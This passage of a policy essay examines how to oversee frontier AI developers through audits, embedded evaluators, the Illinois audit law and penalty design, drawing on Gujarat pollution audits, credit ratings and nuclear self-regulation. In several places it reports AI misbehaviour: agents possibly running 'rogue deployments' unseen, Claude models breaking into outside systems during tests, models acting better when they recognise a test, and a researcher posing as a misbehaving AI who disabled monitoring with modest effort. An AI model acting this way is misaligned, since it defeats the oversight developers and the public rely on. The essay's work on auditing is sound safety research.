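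Leading developers may also want rules that require little of them but keep competitors out. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may wish to turn their existing practices into law, which would force competitors to match them without requiring new spending of their own. Such a rule would not fix weaknesses in the leaders' practices. To avoid shutting out smaller developers, the body could publish an estimate of what each rule would cost a new entrant, use part of the levy to pay for smaller developers' first tests, and phase in the remaining duties over a year. It shouldn't exempt small companies from tests for biological weapons, because their models could be just as dangerous.

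### Signs of capture

Outsiders will rarely see a memo that proves intent, but they can watch for patterns. Each pattern may have an innocent explanation, so it should prompt an investigation but not be treated as proof.

| Sign | Records that would reveal it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators often join a developer they recently tested | A public register of staff departures | Few other employers need their skills |
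| Many models score just below a threshold and almost none just above it | Test scores for every model | Developers added safeguards until they passed |
| The body learns of a breach and does nothing for months | A dated log of reports and decisions | The evidence was ambiguous |
| A requirement loosens shortly before a member's launch | Votes, written reasons and meeting logs | The old test was obsolete |
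| A new rule closely follows one developer's own policy | Drafts and company submissions | That developer had the best method |
| Developers do much better on announced tests than on surprise ones | Results from both kinds of test | The surprise tests were harder |
| Public directors side with industry more often as their terms end | Each director's voting record | Experience changed their minds |

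The body should start publishing these records in its first year, because nobody can show it has drifted without knowing where it began. Christie and Schultz could find the missing odd eighths because they had detailed Nasdaq price data. Some AI test results will be too dangerous to publish, but the body could give a few outside statisticians confidential access to the scores and let them report any suspicious pattern without its permission.

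## Checking that companies comply

Statisticians can find a suspicious pattern in test scores only if the scores are genuine. Developers run most safety tests themselves, so someone else has to check whether they ran them properly and reported all the results. Regulators have long left much of this kind of checking to private auditors, with mixed success, and in 2026 AI developers began to give similar outsiders access.

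### What a checker has to see

A checker needs access to the models that a developer uses internally, which can be stronger than the ones on sale. METR had access to unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working in these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Testing public models alone could not have supported these conclusions, because they depend on how the companies use and monitor their agents.

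Safety test records have to include the runs that went badly. If a company runs a biology test ten times and publishes only the most reassuring result, outsiders won't know about the other nine. Checkers also need access to information withheld from the public. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

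Incident logs matter because companies miss things in their own. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August 2026, while collecting material for METR, it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed. Having to hand over the files exposed the gap before METR had examined anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

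Staff know about shortcuts and arguments that don't appear in any log, and they will speak more freely if their managers aren't in the room. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. A checker should also be able to attack a company's safeguards. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR still thinks current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

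Developers have usually given evaluators access for one model or one report at a time, so a developer that dislikes a review can decline to invite the evaluator back without breaking a promise. Suppose an evaluator values next year's access at 10 and the publication of a harsh finding at 3. If publishing the finding raises the chance of losing access by 40 percentage points, the evaluator gains 3 but takes an expected loss of 4, so a softer report is tempting. Standing access, guaranteed by law or by a contract that the developer can't end alone, removes that expected loss.

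### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and send the readings to the state regulator.

Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Control plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) on average, while taking all the readings at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

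Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for these private audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 they placed 233 plants, chosen at random, in a treatment group, and left 240 under the old system as a control group. The treatment had four parts:

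1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

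Near the end of the study, the researchers repeated readings at a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported airborne particles above the legal limit at only 7 per cent of control plants, but the researchers found them above the limit at 59 per cent. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings at control plants falsely showed compliance.

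False reports of compliance were about 80 per cent less common in the treatment group, where roughly 5 per cent of readings were false. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more violations under the new terms, so the reform changed how firms behaved rather than only attracting honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty control plants, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings.

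The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The way the regulator penalised plants probably explains this, since honest audits changed behaviour where plants expected a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over a limit, but in more than 70 per cent where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

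The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They can't tell how much each part contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

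Almost the same incentive problem arises when AI developers choose and pay their evaluators, but a model's dangers are harder to measure than a factory's emissions. Two engineers who disagree about a chimney can both sample the smoke, whereas no instrument accurately measures how far a model would help someone build a weapon. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, a limitation that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own. AI is easier to recheck in one respect, because a second team can test an exact copy of the model that the first team tested, while a factory's emissions change between visits.

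Another difference is that Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, so the researchers could assign them at random and compare many results. With about five frontier developers, random assignment would still stop a company from picking its evaluator, but a year's results would be too few to show much statistically. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor has a lot to learn about a client. They also warn that rechecks might become less effective after the two-year trial if the recheckers began to collude with the auditors.

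### Credit ratings that issuers paid for

Credit rating agencies had more skill than Gujarat's auditors, and more money and reputation at stake, yet the same conflict of interest seems to have affected their work before the 2008 crisis. In a 2011 study summarised by Duflo and colleagues, Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences in the companies' quality can't easily explain the gap.

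Another 2011 study, by John Griffin and Dragon Tang, examined how one agency rated collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these investments more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. An AI evaluator should therefore keep the staff who negotiate contracts separate from those who write the findings.

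Making the client pay in advance is only a partial remedy. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to take payment upfront. This stops an issuer from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but not from choosing another agency next time. A few well-known firms with reputations to protect dominate AI evaluation, but that doesn't help much either, because the same was true of credit rating.

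### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic. He wanted them to check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Bank regulation has a precedent for this, as some supervisors work inside the largest banks.

Anthropic announced the first such team on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries architecture details could leak, because METR also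 works with other developers, but that it aims to share them case by case where the stakes justify it. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic can't see the team's work.

METR takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It relies on donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing what it covers.

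Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the highest tier also get access similar to an employee's.

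Anthropic also plans to use Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Anthropic's stated conditions for a good evaluator include holding no shares in the developer and not depending on it for money. Faculty's independence seems questionable by these standards, because Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards together.

Anthropic didn't reach these terms easily. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all of its discussions. Both companies feared leaks of trade secrets, a fair concern because the details that would help a rival are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

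OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

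The most obvious weakness of these teams is their small size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Six people can probably do useful, thorough work on a few questions, but they can't vouch for the company as a whole.

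### The Illinois audit

Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered for these arrangements, but Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an annual audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first counts as one, if that is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, check the developer's compliance with the state's AI safety law, and assess its internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes.

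According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor's report describes where the developer has or hasn't complied and makes recommendations. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

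The duty to open the files is an advance because a developer can't withdraw access after a bad review. But the developer still hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. The ban on financial interests presumably covers shares but not the audit fee, since otherwise auditors couldn't be paid. The public will read a summary from the company rather than the auditor's full report. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the central question is whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. That largely means publishing a safety framework and following it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

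Amodei (2026) now wants federal law to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

### METR's reviews of the August risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, where a model's behaviour conflicts with its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

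METR's first assessment of Anthropic's Risk Report came on 20 October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic offered employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

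The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind its conclusion would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

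The risk report lists several things that such methods could miss. Models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes. Dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, or only in situations that testers haven't tried. Reviewers can't find any of these by reading a report more carefully, so the review's conclusion is a judgement about how convincing Anthropic's argument was.

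METR had much greater access when it reviewed another chapter, and it reached a more worrying conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on extensive non-public data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outsider would have struggled to support that conclusion from the public report alone.

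The public still can't check all of METR's reasoning. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's disclosure that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The right to disclose redactions is valuable because it lets readers know that evidence is missing. But a developer that can redact crucial evidence is still partly judging itself, so someone independent of both the developer and the evaluator should rule on disputes over redactions.

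METR has also found a good way to show whether a developer's comments have softened a review. METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February report and explained the differences.

### Shared funders and personal ties

Critics of private evaluators compare them to accounting firms and conclude that only government can do the job. They have some reason to worry. Labs and evaluators recruit from the same small field, so an evaluator may be judging the work of a former colleague or a possible future employer. An evaluator that refuses company money could still depend on a donor who has invested in a developer, as Tallinn and Moskovitz have. Developers also still choose which evaluators to give access to.

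METR's published record is the best reply to the concern that evaluators with ties to AI companies will protect them. METR called a company's report far from adequate and suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold, which an evaluator protecting a friend would be unlikely to do. People who took up this work because they fear AI may even lean towards strictness. The Gujarat results also suggest that evaluators with ties can do the job well, because the same audit firms became much more accurate once their terms changed. Good terms may therefore matter more than finding people with no connections, who would be scarce and might not understand the models.

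That record is limited because Anthropic had little to lose by accepting METR's criticism. In both reviews of the August report, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the overall risk was low. A much harder case will come when an evaluator thinks a valuable, finished model is too dangerous to use. Shared assumptions could also matter more than favours. Safety researchers on both sides may agree too readily about which dangers deserve attention, much as Nasdaq's regulator may have grown used to the dealers' convention.

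Evaluators should publish their main donors, those donors' holdings in AI companies, and the jobs their staff have held or been promised. At least one reviewer of each developer should come from outside the group that usually does these reviews, perhaps from a government laboratory or a firm that investigates computer break-ins. Disclosure would let others judge whether a tie to a developer mattered, though these steps wouldn't remove every tie.

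### Why a certificate ages quickly

Anthropic's report covered its models up to 15 July. METR's two reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after that date, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. METR estimated, with wide uncertainty, that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. At that pace, a certificate that used to stay informative for six months would stay informative for about three.

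A model can also become more dangerous without new training if its developer connects it to new tools, lets it work longer without supervision or changes the filters around it. rud.is reports that one of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed. A certificate that was accurate just before the gap opened would have been misleading for those eleven months.

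| What the checker examines | What makes the result out of date | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One model at one date | New training, tools or safeguards | Dangers during training and internal use |
| The company's process | New methods or staff | An unsafe model that went through every step |
| Live records and safeguards | Little, while access continues | Anything the records leave out |

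Certifying a company's process covers models that don't exist yet. An auditor can ask who has the authority to stop a release, whether testers are free to report bad news, and whether the company investigates every incident. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for dealing with misalignment than judging one model when it goes on sale. But an auditor who certifies the process still has to test some models.

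Continuous monitoring finds failures sooner than annual audits. If a filter breaks at a random moment, an annual audit would find the fault after six months on average, while an automatic weekly attempt to get past the filter would find it after three or four days. These tests take little effort to repeat once somebody has written them. They work best on safeguards that clearly hold or fail, and they can't show whether a model has hidden aims.

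The three methods suit different kinds of checks. Automatic probes could test the safeguards every week, an embedded team could watch training and incidents throughout the year, and an annual audit could examine the company's process. A pre-release review would still make sense for a model much more capable than the last. The review would have an expiry date and a list of changes that would cancel it sooner.

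### A procedure for AI audits

Six organisations already do some of this work at Anthropic or OpenAI, or are preparing to: METR, SecureBio, Faculty, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. That is barely enough to begin assigning evaluators to five developers, and few of the six cover every risk. A rule-keeping body could still adapt the Gujarat reforms in seven steps:

1. The body accredits evaluators for particular risks, and excludes any with shares in a developer or other business from it.
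2. It assigns each developer an evaluator by random draw from those without a conflict. The assignment lasts three years, and the same evaluator can't serve the same developer twice in a row.
3. It pays a fixed fee from a common fund, set high enough to cover the work. No developer can negotiate the fee or delay it.
4. Developers give standing access to internal models, complete test records, incident logs and staff. The evaluator reports any refusal as a finding.
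5. Developers keep an exact copy of each model and its safeguards as the evaluator tested them. A second team, also chosen at random, repeats a fifth of the tests within two weeks, without telling the evaluator beforehand which ones.
6. The body plants known flaws in practice models and pays a bonus to evaluators who find them, since repeating a bad test would only reproduce its mistakes.
7. The evaluator publishes on a fixed date. A panel that answers to the body decides any dispute over redactions.

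Three-year assignments balance the time evaluators spend learning a developer's systems against the risk that they start thinking like its staff. If a new team needs three months to learn the systems, it loses a quarter of its time under yearly rotation but only about 8 per cent over three years. Longer terms would reduce that loss only a little further and would increase the risk.

The rechecks should discourage widespread falsification. If an evaluator falsifies 10 of 50 tests and the second team repeats 10 chosen at random, the team has about a 92 per cent chance of repeating at least one falsified test. If the evaluator falsifies only one, the chance is 20 per cent. The second team should therefore always repeat the tests that matter most, such as those for biological weapons.

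Assigning a team of 12 to each of five developers would take 60 evaluators. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $30 million a year. Rechecking a fifth of their work would add about $6 million. Another $10 million for computing and practice models and $4 million for administration would bring the total to $50 million. These assumptions are rough, and computing could easily cost more, but the total is half of what a draft House bill implies for CAISI's testing.

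Developers' engineers would also have to spend time answering questions, and every rotation would let another group of outsiders see valuable secrets. The body could reduce the risk of leaks by assigning a separate team to each developer, logging access and requiring paid leave before an evaluator joins a competitor. Evaluators might also delay a safe model by reporting a danger that isn't there, so the body should leave some practice models without a planted flaw and reduce evaluators' bonuses for false alarms.

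The body could begin by assigning only the second team at random, while developers keep the evaluators they already have. This would need perhaps a dozen people and could start under a contract. The body would also learn how often two competent teams disagree about the same model, which it should know before attaching penalties to their findings.

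## Penalties and the incentive to obey

When a model fails its tests, the developer changes its behaviour only if it expects consequences. In the Gujarat experiment, honest audits cut pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, whose owners had reason to fear closure. Several industries have tried to maintain safety rules with much weaker threats, and researchers have studied the American chemical industry's attempt especially closely.

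### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

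The codes specified procedures but not results. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste but set no targets, so a company could in theory comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association could expel members but had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

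Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Between 130 and 160 of those companies belonged to Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

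Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement stopped being statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme did harm, but the researchers found no sign that it helped. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the decade, so members could advertise real reductions that Responsible Care may have done nothing to cause.

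In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain the study's weaknesses. Companies that expected trouble cutting pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Few plants changed their membership status, so the stricter comparison relied on few cases. Some production figures were also unreliable, since a plant whose output had fallen by 20 per cent might report its production ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

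In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining the programme from the effect of the kind of company that joined, partly by predicting each company's membership from the characteristics of its other plants. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

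The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different statistical method gave only 0.66, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The contrast may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm its neighbours. A voluntary AI programme might similarly reduce the failures that cost developers money but do little about risks to everyone else.

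Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, which should have helped if the main problem was companies assessing themselves. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports no discernible effect on emissions. These results can't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that better checking achieves little when failure has few consequences. A chemical company that failed certification risked, at worst, losing its membership of a trade association, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant.

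Responsible Care does seem to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King report in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. This helped the members, but it may also have given them less reason to put pressure on a careless member. An AI standards body could have the same effect if its approval reassured the public about developers that hadn't changed their practices.

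### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Peer pressure has worked better among American nuclear companies. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 convinced them that one company's accident could close every reactor in the country. That December they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects and grades their plants.

After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each nuclear plant for two weeks every two years. Many of them worked for other nuclear companies, so they knew what to look for. INPO then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

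Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes one chief executive calling this "management by embarrassment".

Good grades also lowered the premiums that nuclear companies paid to insure their plants through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably have lost its cover.

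The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant, backed the pressure that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) put on plant owners. In the mid-1980s INPO's inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. For more than two years INPO sent letters, met executives and reinspected the plant, with little result. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a recovery plan, a panel that INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. This happened only after the NRC had closed the plant, though people in the industry remember it as proof of INPO's power.

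INPO at first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, and inspectors softened their wording because chief executives worried about the publicity. The inspectors became franker after INPO restricted each report to the plant's owner. An AI body would face the same trade-off between frankness and openness, but it would have to publish more than INPO does unless a public agency could see everything. The body could publish each developer's breaches and grades and keep the technical details confidential.

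The industry's record improved. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical reactor in the 1980s produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 those figures were 91 per cent and zero. INPO was responsible for only part of the improvement. Taylor and Wolak also point to changes at the NRC, mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and pricing schemes that rewarded companies for keeping their reactors running. Much of what INPO asked for was also profitable, because companies sell more electricity when their reactors break down less often.

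In his talk *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, who used to run INPO, explained why other industries have struggled to copy INPO. The table applies his reasons, and some from John Taylor and Frank Wolak, to AI.

| Condition | Nuclear companies | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis that threatened them all | Three Mile Island | Several incidents, but nothing comparable yet |
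| Limited competition | Mostly regional, often with regulated prices | Intense and worldwide |
| Similar technology and few secrets | Yes | Similar methods, but closely guarded details |
| Few enough leaders to fit in one room | 26 | About a dozen at most |
| An agency that can shut them down | The NRC | No US agency with a standing power to do so |
| A shared insurer that sees the grades | Yes | No |

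Frontier AI clearly resembles the nuclear power industry only in having a small number of leaders. The most important difference is probably competition. In Taylor and Wolak's figures, a reactor that spends $15 to produce a megawatt-hour normally sells it for $50 to $60, but in the summer of 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would make a profit of about $40,000 an hour at normal prices and almost $3 million an hour at the peak, which would strongly tempt its operator to postpone a safety shutdown. An AI developer may be similarly tempted to avoid safety delays at every launch.

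### How electricity rules became compulsory

American power companies had voluntary reliability rules for decades. After a major blackout in 1965, they created a council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write standards for keeping the grid stable. NERC could criticise a company that ignored the standards but couldn't fine it. By the late 1990s, NERC itself was asking Congress for enforceable rules, but the legislation stalled.

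On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. A software fault had silenced the control room's alarms, so the operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread to eight states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power. A joint investigation by the American and Canadian governments found that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary standards, and its first recommendation was to make them compulsory.

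Congress did so in August 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, chose NERC as the official standards body in 2006 and approved 83 of its standards in March 2007. They became enforceable that June, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. FERC has at least 30 days to review a fine imposed by NERC before it takes effect. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

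This is an encouraging precedent for the labs' planned Standards Authority. The voluntary years were useful because Congress could give legal force to a working organisation and FERC could approve standards that engineers already understood. But it took a blackout to get the law through, and even after the blackout the change took nearly four years. An AI disaster might do far more damage before Congress acted.

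Some important rules also stayed voluntary even though membership was compulsory. When cold weather disabled power plants in Texas in 2011, investigators recommended better preparation for winter, but for years NERC offered only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze caused a much larger failure there, and more than 200 people died. FERC approved compulsory cold-weather standards that August.

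### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company would gain G by breaking a rule, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is F. The company loses on average by breaking the rule if p × F is greater than G. In the example of companies A and B, detection was certain, so the penalty only had to exceed the gain of 4.

If a developer would gain $400 million by releasing a model without the required tests, and has a one in four chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed $400 million ÷ 0.25, or $1.6 billion, to make skipping the tests unprofitable on average. A $1 billion penalty would cost the developer an average of $250 million, leaving it $150 million ahead.

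New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even if New York caught every breach, a $1 million fine would be one four-hundredth of the gain in this example. The Act may still work for duties that cost little to meet, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident, because a company gains little by neglecting them and might be embarrassed if it did. But it gives a developer almost no financial reason to delay a valuable model. The European Union's maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, just short of the $1.6 billion required.

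Critics of FINRA say its fines are too small. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA can also suspend or bar brokers, but a large firm might reasonably expect only a fine.

Raising the chance of detection is often easier than raising the fine. If evaluators with standing access detected three breaches in four, a penalty of about $533 million would be enough. Taking away the gain also helps. Without better detection, if a developer that is caught also has to give up the $400 million, the fine only has to exceed $1.2 billion for the total loss to exceed $1.6 billion.

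A discount for confessing can help too, but the body has to set it carefully. With a fine of $1.6 billion, a developer that has broken the rule and stays silent expects to lose $400 million, so it will confess only if confessing costs less than that. But if confessing costs $300 million, a developer could skip the tests, gain $400 million, confess and keep $100 million. A fine of $2.4 billion, reduced to $500 million for those who confess, removes that profit. A developer that stays silent now expects to lose $600 million, so confessing is better, and complying is better still because both penalties exceed the $400 million gain. The body could be more generous about accidents, such as a model escaping during a test, because the developer didn't profit from them and other companies need to hear about them quickly.

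These calculations assume that the developer knows its odds of being caught and cares only about money. Managers may overestimate their chances of escaping detection, especially if they are convinced the model is safe. Some will obey a rule because they think it is right or because their staff would object to breaking it. Smaller penalties could therefore be enough for many breaches, but a body shouldn't rely on goodwill to prevent the most profitable ones.

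### Fines, suspensions and other penalties

| Penalty | What the developer loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A fixed sum or a share of its revenue | A rich company may treat it as a cost |
| Suspension of a model | That model's sales, and customers who switch | Hurts people who rely on the model |
| Loss of market access | All its sales in a country | Little effect on free models or internal use |
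| Loss of liability protection | A defence against some lawsuits | Worth little if lawsuits are unlikely |
| Publicity | The trust of customers, staff and investors | They may not understand the breach or care |
| Higher insurance premiums | Extra money every year | The increase may be small beside the gain |

Suspension has two advantages over a fine. It takes a possibly dangerous model out of use, and its cost rises automatically with the model's value. If a company skips 30 days of testing and has a one in four chance of getting caught, a suspension of more than 120 days would outweigh the expected gain, assuming each day of sales is worth the same. The body wouldn't need to estimate the company's profits. In practice, the first weeks after a launch may be worth more than later ones, so the body should make the suspension somewhat longer.

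Barring a developer from a country's market is a more severe penalty, but the government would rarely want to impose it, and a developer that earns little there could ignore it. A developer could also lose its liability shield, for example if the government revokes the licence of its private regulator, but this matters mainly to companies that expect many lawsuits.

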